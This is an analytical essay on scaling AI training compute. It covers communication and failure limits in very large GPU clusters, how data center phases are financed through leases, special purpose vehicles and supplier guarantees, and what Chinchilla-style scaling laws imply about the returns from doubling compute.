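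*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Meta that trained a model with several trillion parameters on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The run used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, and a step took about 20 seconds. Suppose the model had two trillion parameters and each gradient value took two bytes. A full set of gradients would then be 4 terabytes, or about half a gigabyte for each GPU in a replica. Meta's software moved more than 40 gigabytes a second per GPU in a small test, so the replicas could in principle exchange gradients in a few hundredths of a second. At that rate, data parallelism across buildings would add very little time to each step.

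Batch size limits how many replicas are useful to add. A developer who doubles the number of replicas can double the batch, so that each replica has as much work as before. But the gradient is an average over the batch, and averaging more text improves it less and less. Beyond the critical batch size, a larger batch gives almost the same gradient, so the model needs almost as many steps as before and the extra chips save little time. In the example above, 98,000 GPUs at Meta's measured speed would process about 74 million tokens per step, and a cluster twice the size would process about 148 million. Whether that exceeds the critical batch size depends on the model and its data, and developers rarely publish the value.

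Alternatively, the developer can keep the batch the same and give each replica half as much text. Computing time then halves, but communication time doesn't. Suppose communication that can't overlap with computing takes 5% of each step. Doubling the number of chips cuts the step to 52.5% of its original length (47.5% computing plus 5% communication), so training runs 1.90 times as fast. A second doubling speeds it up by a further factor of only 1.83, and each later doubling helps less.

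### Measured returns from adding chips

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez et al., 2024) found that adding accelerators quickly brought diminishing returns, even with well-tuned hardware and software. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimated that, for a three-month run, data movement would significantly reduce utilization above about 10^28 FLOP and make runs above about 10^31 FLOP infeasible with the technology of the time. The lower figure is 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, or a little over four doublings. According to the paper, larger batches or differently shaped models could raise both limits.

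*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports fairly encouraging measurements from Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. The engineers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 to 4,096 GPUs and kept about 80% of the ideal speed at the largest size, so 128 times as many GPUs did about 102 times as much work. Each of the seven doublings multiplied the speed by 1.94 on average, although the last few probably gained less.

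The engineers found that the chips were inefficiently exchanging many small messages and that a software fault had made large runs unstable. After the fixes, each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 31% of an H100's 16-bit peak, near the bottom of the typical range of 30–50%.

Meta's results suggest that communication isn't yet a hard limit at 100,000 chips. Si and colleagues rewrote the software that moves data between GPUs and shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. The newer cluster's network also has more capacity. Its links between zones can carry about 36% of the traffic that the chips can send, up from about 14% in the Llama 3 cluster. With these improvements, Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 98,000 H100s. If the run used 16-bit numbers, utilization was about 45%, in the upper part of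 the typical range. That figure applies only while every chip is working.

### How often large clusters fail

In a conventional training run, one broken GPU stops all the others. The developer removes the faulty machine, loads the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeats the work done since. The chance of a failure grows with the number of parts. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a typical GPU runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or about 9 to 11 years. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one would fail roughly every hour, even if nothing else broke.

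Other parts do break. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, one every 3.1 hours. (Some papers give 2.78 hours, which would mean about 466 interruptions and probably includes planned ones.) Salpekar and colleagues give newer rates of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, and one every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The table extends each rate to larger clusters, assuming eight GPUs per server and a constant interruption rate per chip.

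| Basis | Hours between interruptions, per GPU | Interval with 100,000 GPUs | Interval with 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |

Reliability per chip seems to have improved after Llama 3 and then worsened at 100,000 GPUs. Failures may therefore grow faster than the number of chips, although the figures come from different jobs and the one for 100,000 GPUs is partly an estimate.

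In the 32,000-GPU job, 78% of interruptions came from hardware. The most common causes were the memory attached to the GPU (23%) and devices on the connection between the GPU and the rest of its server (18%). Silent data corruption, in which a chip keeps running but returns wrong numbers, was rarer but harder to handle. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the engineers used the position of those parameters to find the faulty server. Meta traced the 37 interruptions of this type to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days.

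Frequent checkpoints limit the work that a failure destroys, but saving also takes time. The Young–Daly formula gives the best compromise. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints and M the average time between failures. Saving costs a share C/T of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so repeated work costs a share T/(2M). The total is smallest when

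T = √(2CM), and the lost share is then about √(2C/M).

For 200,000 GPUs at the Llama 3 rate, M, the mean time between interruptions, is 15.2 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes 60 seconds, the cluster should save every five and a half minutes and loses about 36% of its time. If saving takes 5 seconds, it should save every minute and a half and loses about 10%.

*Checkmate* (2025) estimates that training Llama 3 wasted more than 300,000 GPU-hours in this way even at the best checkpoint frequency, or 1.4% of the run's 21 million. The lost share grows with the square root of the number of chips, so the same checkpointing method would waste about 5% on 200,000 GPUs, which is manageable if checkpoints are the only problem.

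The formula leaves out restarts, which waste more time. If each restart takes time R, restarts use up roughly another R/M of the total time, and this share doubles whenever the number of chips doubles. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional restart takes about 10 minutes at their scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. If the cluster doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 chips, a failure would occur about every 9 minutes, before a restart could finish, so a conventional run would stop making progress.

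### Recovering faster

Much of the delay comes from finding the fault and reconnecting the chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers tens of thousands of incidents over three months. Most produced an error message, which engineers could usually trace within 15 minutes. But about one in ten was a hang, in which the job stopped without any message, and the usual software waits 30 or 60 minutes before it reports one. Another 17% were deliberate stops to change the code, which engineers keep improving during a run that lasts for months.

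ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, saves time by removing a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one, and replacing them with spares that have already passed their tests. In trials on 16,384 GPUs, the spares made recovery up to 11 times as fast. The system also saves a checkpoint after every step and keeps the backup on other machines in the cluster, which slows training by less than 0.9%. On a cluster with 20-second steps and a failure every 15 minutes, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would together take up about 2% of the time, compared with 36% in the Young–Daly example with 60-second saves.

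With these methods, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. A much larger cluster would spend a smaller share. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a cluster of 9,600 GPUs would have a failure about every 5.3 hours, so a 3% loss works out to about 9.5 minutes per failure. With 200,000 GPUs and a failure every 15 minutes, losing 9.5 minutes each time would waste more than 60% of the time.

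Meta's solution, developed by Salpekar and colleagues, takes only the replica with the broken part offline while the other 11 keep training. When the failed replica is ready, it copies the current state of the model from the healthy ones and rejoins. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica has to hold the complete model in memory, so the team settled on 10 to 20.

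The researchers calculate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming each failure stalls training for a total of three minutes. In the one full-scale test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when the team shut down a replica and for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. With stalls that long, effective training time would be about 71%. The team expects to cut the total to three minutes by fixing a software bug and the delay from its power-smoothing software, but it hadn't yet repeated the test with those fixes.

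A missing replica also means that some steps train on less text, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested for this harm with small models (three billion active parameters) on 256 GPUs. They removed up to three replicas at a time for as many as 4,000 steps and found no lasting difference in loss or in scores on coding, reasoning and math. They couldn't repeat the comparison at full size, because few companies can afford to run such a large job twice.

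By these numbers, the next doubling of the cluster would yield clearly less than double the training compute unless the software improves. With 200,000 GPUs in 24 replicas, a failure every 9 minutes and three-minute stalls, the cluster would train about 64% of the time, compared with 80% at 100,000 GPUs. Twice the chips would therefore do about 1.6 times the training, or about 1.3 times with the stalls from the actual test. Better software could improve both figures, for example by detecting a failure sooner than the 60 seconds that Meta's system waits.

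### Utilization at Colossus

Public figures for a developer's real utilization are rare. The best-known is for SpaceXAI, then called xAI. The Information reported in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* that the company's utilization had been around 11% in the preceding weeks, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier. A researcher at a rival company called 11% very low but said most competitors find it hard to exceed 40%.

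Tom's Hardware attributes the 11% figure to Colossus 1 and, following a report by the broker Mirae Asset Securities, blames the site's mix of chips. The site grew in phases as supplies arrived, and by this account it holds about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 Blackwell GPUs. In a synchronized run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. This is a disadvantage of phased construction, but it is too small to explain the 11%. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the site has the capacity of 250,000 H100s. If every chip ran at the pace of an H100, the site would do the work of 220,000. This 12% loss would reduce utilization from 40% to about 35%.

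The Information's own explanation is more plausible. It says the 11% covers all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, and that researchers run experiments in bursts, then leave chips idle while they study the results. Frequent failures could account for part of the remaining shortfall, since conventional restarts alone would have reduced Meta's 45% to about 20%. If xAI raised utilization from 11% to 40%, it would get 3.6 times as much training from the same chips. That is equivalent to almost two doublings of the cluster, or about a year of growth at the record pace.

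It is also uncertain whether Colossus 1 ever worked as one cluster. Its first 100,000 chips are in four halls of 25,000, and according to unconfirmed rumors, the halls couldn't run as a single system. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues disagreed, and in September 2025 called the site the largest "single-coherent cluster" in full operation. When Anthropic took over the site in May 2026, it said it would use the capacity mainly to serve users. Mixed chips and separate halls matter much less for serving users than for training, because the chips can answer different requests without waiting for each other. According to Mirae Asset, SpaceXAI had by then moved its main training work to Colossus 2, where all the chips are of the Blackwell generation.

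### Training across several sites

Meta's run in four buildings is a small version of training across several sites. Each replica stayed inside one building, and only gradients crossed between buildings. The same layout could work over longer distances if the link has enough bandwidth. For the two-trillion-parameter example, each of two sites would have to send the other 4 terabytes in every 20-second step, or 1.6 terabits a second if the transfer is spread over the whole step. If the chips have to wait for the exchange and it can take no more than two seconds, the link needs 16 terabits a second in each direction. Delay matters much less, since light crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

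Splitting a run this way eases local constraints, because each site has its own grid connection, turbines and permits, and a lost ballot measure in one county doesn't affect the others. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues leave Google out of their comparison of single clusters because it already trains across data centers. But the total number of chips still determines how often something fails, and the critical batch size still limits how many replicas are useful. Developers who link several sites can get past a power shortage at any one of them, but they will then face the same limits on communication and reliability as the owner of one very large site.

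Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to split across distant sites than pretraining is. Much of its computation is inference, which separate groups of chips can do without exchanging data at every step. As developers put more of their compute into RL, the size of the largest single site should matter less.

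## Company accounts and contracts: how each phase is paid for

Doubling a site costs about as much as its owner has already spent there. Newer chips reduce the bill somewhat because they do more computing per dollar. But the largest sites now cost tens of billions of dollars, and few companies can pay for the next doubling out of their own earnings. How long clusters keep doubling at the present pace therefore depends partly on who is willing to pay or lend.

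### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at about $35 billion when it had about 1.1 GW of total facility power and 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is $32 billion per gigawatt, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The chips probably explain much of the gap, since Amazon designs its own and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. At these rates, the finished Abilene campus, with nearly 1.2 GW of total facility power, would cost between $37 billion and $59 billion. It uses Nvidia chips, so the upper half of that range is more likely.

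The loans behind Anthropic's data centers give a rough idea of how the cost divides between chips and buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders committed $34.5 billion for racks of Google TPUs that need slightly more than 1 GW, and another $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT power.

| What the loans pay for | Debt per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
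| Chips in finished racks, with their network links | up to $34.5 billion | about three quarters |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $10.6 billion | about a quarter |

The true share for buildings is probably a little higher, because developers also put in their own money. It varies a lot between sites, with debt of $7.7 billion per gigawatt at the Abernathy site and $13.3 billion at River Bend. Chips are the largest expense at every site, and the owner can order them last.

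### Paying from a cloud company's own cash

New Carlisle has the simplest arrangement. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic pays to use it, so Amazon pays upfront and earns the money back over several years. The limit on this method is operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. Free cash flow is what remains after the company buys property and equipment.

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using trends fitted to their quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so the ratio of spending to cash flow was rising by 38% a year. If these trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow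 trend earlier moved that date by about a quarter in either direction.

The table compares the trend with the actual results. Oracle's results, for the quarter from June to August, come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and the rest come from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | When spending would pass cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
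| Oracle | already had | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | third quarter of 2026 | −$31.5 billion |

The forecast for the group was right or slightly late, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) finds that combined spending had already exceeded cash flow in the second quarter. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative well before their trends implied. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that capital spending at the four companies other than Oracle rose 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow rose 10.4%.

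A single quarter can exaggerate the problem, as it did for Alphabet, which paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Microsoft's surplus looks better than it should because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late, so the company spent about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion.

These companies now depend on outside money to keep up the pace of their spending, though none is short of money yet. All five were profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison, and Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in June by selling shares (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft*). At 70% growth a year, capital spending doubles every 16 months, but if it could grow only as fast as operating cash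 flow, it would double about every 40 months. S&P, the rating agency, expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029.

### Leases and borrowing against sites or chips

At Abilene, Oracle buys the chips and rents the computing capacity to OpenAI under a long contract. This spares OpenAI from paying tens of billions of dollars in advance, but Oracle takes the risk that OpenAI can't pay later. Oracle's capital spending rose from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion a quarter within a year, and its debt has reached $125 billion. It also has less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger competitors, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Oracle has begun to shift some of the financing to customers. In the same quarter, it signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that need no additional capital from it,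 because the customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, as 龙 reports in *甲骨文电话会*.

Alternatively, a developer and its investors can set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists for one deal. This company borrows the money, owns the site and repays its lenders from the developer's rent. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the site. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl have this kind of arrangement for Meta's Hyperion campus. A special purpose vehicle can also own only the chips, which is how SpaceXAI raised money for GPUs at Colossus 2. Chips are worse security than buildings because they age faster, so lenders want to be repaid sooner.

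The Information's *Who Can Afford the AI Buildout?* reports that Microsoft and Google use their size and credit to spread the risk, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI borrow more heavily relative to what they own.

Suppliers can narrow that gap. A chipmaker profits from every chip a developer installs, so it may promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the developer stops paying. The chipmaker usually pays nothing at the start, and the developer gets a lower interest rate.

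### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic

Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic's borrowing concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing capacity. Anthropic is a good test because it made its plans while it was fairly small. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt for this program. Investors agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were relying on growth that hadn't happened yet.

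The larger loan, $34.5 billion, is for chips. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay out the loan in about 16 installments, averaging roughly $2.2 billion, as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

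| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (repaid before B) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 (repaid before B) | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B (repaid last) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Investors in part B rely on Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the racks, and charge 2.75 percentage points more than investors in A2. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because A2 investors are also repaid first.

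The buildings follow the same pattern. Five project companies borrowed to construct data centers that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent for Anthropic's use. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease, and lenders have provided $3.2 billion at 7.75%. That rate suggests the lenders see considerable risk even with Google's support.

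Epoch AI argues that Anthropic needed a credible promise to pay rent, not $50 billion of its own, and that suppliers with long track records made that promise credible. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so it should now be able to support much larger loans.

This conclusion assumes that revenue keeps growing, the first loans perform well, other developers can copy the arrangement, and the suppliers' guarantees grow with the projects. The last assumption looks the weakest. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. At up to $29 billion for each gigawatt or so, Broadcom's guarantees would total something like $500 billion, although its exposure on each loan shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Investors have so far lent only $4.5 billion, or 13% of the chip loan, without Broadcom's support.

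### Evidence that money could become the limit

The Information's article on a panel of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda executives presents capital as the main bottleneck. These smaller cloud companies buy chips and rent them out, and they have to borrow for nearly everything they build. Their experience is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, since lenders can be generous to a borrower with Google's support and strict with everyone else. Elon Musk went further in October 2026, writing that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from other businesses. Musk sells computing capacity in competition with these companies, so he isn't neutral.

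Anthropic's securities filing supports a milder version of this concern, warning that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders and that capacity may come late, cost more or never arrive if those lenders withdraw. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $895 billion. About $214 billion of this is conditional (for example on a supplier finding financing, facilities or permits) or covers contracts that one side can end. Nearly all of the conditional part falls due after September 2027, so trouble in the debt markets would mostly affect later phases rather than those now opening.

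Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its existing commitments in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Without further growth, the commitments alone would take all of its revenue. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, so a shortfall isn't imminent. However, about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity.

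This gamble has worked so far. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. Revenue grew much faster than the cost of the capacity that the company had ordered in advance. If revenue growth slowed, that cost would take up a larger share of revenue than planned.

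OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic to pay for new phases. Its annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, compared with $65 billion at Anthropic in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. OpenAI's figure had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, after growing slowly earlier in the year. Oracle also needs that growth to continue because it has built Abilene for OpenAI.

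The delayed phases are weak evidence of a financing limit because the known causes are mostly physical. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because of the late deliveries (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Oracle's New Mexico site still needs an air permit, and Bloomberg has reported that its gas pipeline is behind schedule. OpenAI did give up an expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took it over. As of the end of 2026, the evidence therefore favors Epoch AI's conclusion for the phases now under construction. The evidence is much weaker for later phases, which depend on revenue and guarantees that don't exist yet.

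### Renting capacity at Colossus

A developer can also add computing capacity without building anything, as Anthropic did by renting chips at the Colossus sites. Anthropic's and SpaceX's securities filings both describe the terms, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two accounts.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
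| Maximum total | about $44–46 billion, through May 2029 | $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| When either side may first give notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The fee works out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.27 an hour. For that fee, SpaceXAI provides Anthropic with the building, power and staff as well as the chips.

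Anthropic has to pay much less than the total of $120.5 billion. It expects full delivery in December 2026, and if it gives notice as early as it can, both agreements will end by about the end of May 2027. Six months at $3.1 billion a month is less than $19 billion, and the minimum is lower because one agreement can end in early April. The agreements therefore guarantee SpaceX only a small part of the $120.5 billion.

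Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. Anthropic also gains flexibility, but at a high price. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its total spending on computing rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

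A developer can add capacity much faster by renting than by building, but it can lose rented capacity just as fast. If SpaceXAI gave notice in January 2027 because it needed the chips for its own training, Anthropic would have about three months to replace them.

### What building in stages is worth

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described the risk of ordering too early in an interview quoted by Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*: "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." A developer that buys too little can't serve its customers. Building in stages lets the developer learn about demand before it spends all the money.

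Suppose a developer plans two phases of 500 MW each. Each phase costs $20 billion, with $5 billion for the building and its power and $15 billion for chips, in line with the split above. The other numbers are invented. Phase one will earn $26 billion over its life, for a profit of $6 billion. Phase two will earn $30 billion if demand is strong (a 60% chance) and $8 billion if it is weak. The second building takes a year to put up, and by then the developer will know from the first phase whether demand is strong or weak.

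The developer can commit to everything now, or it can wait a year before starting phase two. If it waits, phase two opens a year later and competitors win some of the customers in the meantime, so we assume that phase two then earns $24 billion instead of $30 billion when demand is strong. As a compromise, the developer can put up the second building now and decide in a year whether to buy chips for it. If demand is weak, it leaves the building empty, because the chips would cost $15 billion and earn only $8 billion.

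| Plan | Profit if demand is strong (60%) | Profit if demand is weak (40%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both phases now | $16 billion | −$6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide on phase two | $10 billion | $6 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Build now, decide on the chips later | $16 billion | $1 billion | $10.0 billion |

The compromise does best because the building takes the longest and most of the money goes to chips. Anthropic takes a similar approach in Anthropic Direct, its program for leasing chips in dedicated data centers. It secures the space early and delays ordering accelerators "until our specific compute needs are more certain".

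The result depends heavily on the probability of strong demand. At 90%, committing to both phases yields an expected $13.8 billion, waiting yields $9.6 billion, and the compromise yields $14.5 billion. A developer confident of strong demand has little reason to hold back, which helps explain why companies sign such large commitments.

The example also assumes that chips arrive as soon as the developer orders them. In a shortage they don't, so developers order early and risk having chips with nowhere to run them. If $15 billion of chips have a useful life of five years and spend the first one in storage because the power is late, the developer loses about $3 billion of their value. That is slightly more than the $2.8 billion that the compromise gained over committing to both phases. The developer also forgoes revenue, which at the June rate for Colossus is about $420 million a month for an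 idle cluster of 110,000 GPUs.

How fast chips lose value is uncertain. Oracle says it renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in the quarter to August 2026 at a price 20% higher than before, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. While computing is scarce, old chips seem to hold their value better than a five-year life would suggest. But a slump that left a developer with too many chips would probably also end the scarcity, so resale value is least dependable when the owner most needs it.

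Building in phases also protects an owner only if the owner has time to learn from one phase before committing to the next. Colossus 2's most recent doubling took 70 days, so SpaceXAI had to order the chips for the larger phase long before it could see how much use the smaller one would get.

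## Controlled experiments: what twice the compute does to a model

Once a new phase is running, its owner can put twice as much compute into one model. Researchers estimate the effect by training many small models that differ only in size and amount of training text. Each doubling helps, but by less than the one before. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Extrapolating the experiments to that scale suggests that doubling pretraining compute removes 10–12% of the prediction error that further training could still remove, which is less than half a percent of the total error.

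### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers calculate a model's loss from the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results over a body of text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of several sizes on each. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so at a given budget, larger models trained on less text. For each budget, a medium-sized model had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had trained on too little text.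 A line fitted through the nine best sizes predicts the best size for a larger budget.

The experiment works only if the training settings suit every run. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, usually falls during training, and it should reach its lowest value at the end of the text. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models, which made training on less text look worse than it was. It concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by the same factor. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion, but on four times as much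 text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, so changing the split between model size and text improved the model without any new hardware.

### The formulas for loss

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by 3.4% (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966), and halving the loss would take 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. The formula lets the loss fall toward zero, but they noted that the curve must eventually flatten because no model can predict text perfectly.

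The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, usually named after Chinchilla, includes that limit:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

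Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original constants were wrong. They didn't have the raw data, so they recovered 240 results from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. One of the original researchers confirmed that the error arose because the fitting software had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected ones agree with the original team's other two methods, which pointed to about 20.

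| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A (model size) | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α (model size exponent) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B (training text) | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β (training text exponent) | 0.285 | 0.366 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the method in different ways and found the advice on splitting compute robust.

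The effect of a doubling follows from the formula. For a compute budget C, the product N × D is fixed at C/6, so making the model 1% larger means using 1% less text. The best split is where the gain from one exactly offsets the loss from the other:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). With the corrected constants, the exponents are 0.513 and 0.487. Twice the compute therefore pays for about 43% more parameters and 40% more text. With this split, both error terms shrink at the same rate:

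loss above the floor ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is −0.178 in the corrected fit, so each doubling of compute removes 11.6% of the loss above the floor. In the original fit, the exponent is −0.155 and each doubling removes 10.2%.

### One more doubling at the largest scale

Under the corrected fit, the best model at 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP has about 1.9 trillion parameters and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Limited model size adds 0.026 to the loss and limited text adds 0.025, putting the loss 0.050 above its floor. Doubling the compute reduces that gap to 0.045.

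| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Reduction from one doubling | As a share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.736 | 2.553 | 0.086 | 3.4% |
| 10^22 | 0.324 | 2.141 | 0.038 | 1.8% |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.017 | 0.8% |
| 3.4 × 10^26 | 0.050 | 1.868 | 0.006 | 0.3% |

At 10^20 FLOP, this formula and the one from Kaplan and colleagues give the same reduction in loss per doubling, 3.4%. They diverge at larger scales because only the newer formula has a floor. Halving the loss above that floor takes 5.6 doublings, or 49 times the compute. If the compute used in training runs doubled every seven months, as the record for the largest site has, 5.6 doublings would take a little over three years.

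These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest of the nine budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the worked example uses about 110,000 times as much compute, which is about 17 doublings. Chinchilla, a much larger run that tested the advice, used about 1/600 of the example's compute. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, five times the predicted gain from the next doubling. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the chart only to about 0.01, which is also more than that gain. With the original constants, the same doubling would reduce the loss above the floor from 0.084 to 0.075, a drop almost 50% larger than the one predicted above.

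Newer papers show how much predictions depend on the formula. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to five published sets of language models, leaving out the 10% of runs that used the most compute, and then predicted the loss of those runs. The typical error was between 2% and 10% of the loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way to combine model size and amount of text. When both formulas were fitted to the whole of one large set of runs, its error in the farthest extrapolations was only about 6% smaller than the Chinchilla formula's. When both were fitted to an L-shaped part of that set, its error was about one-sixth as large.

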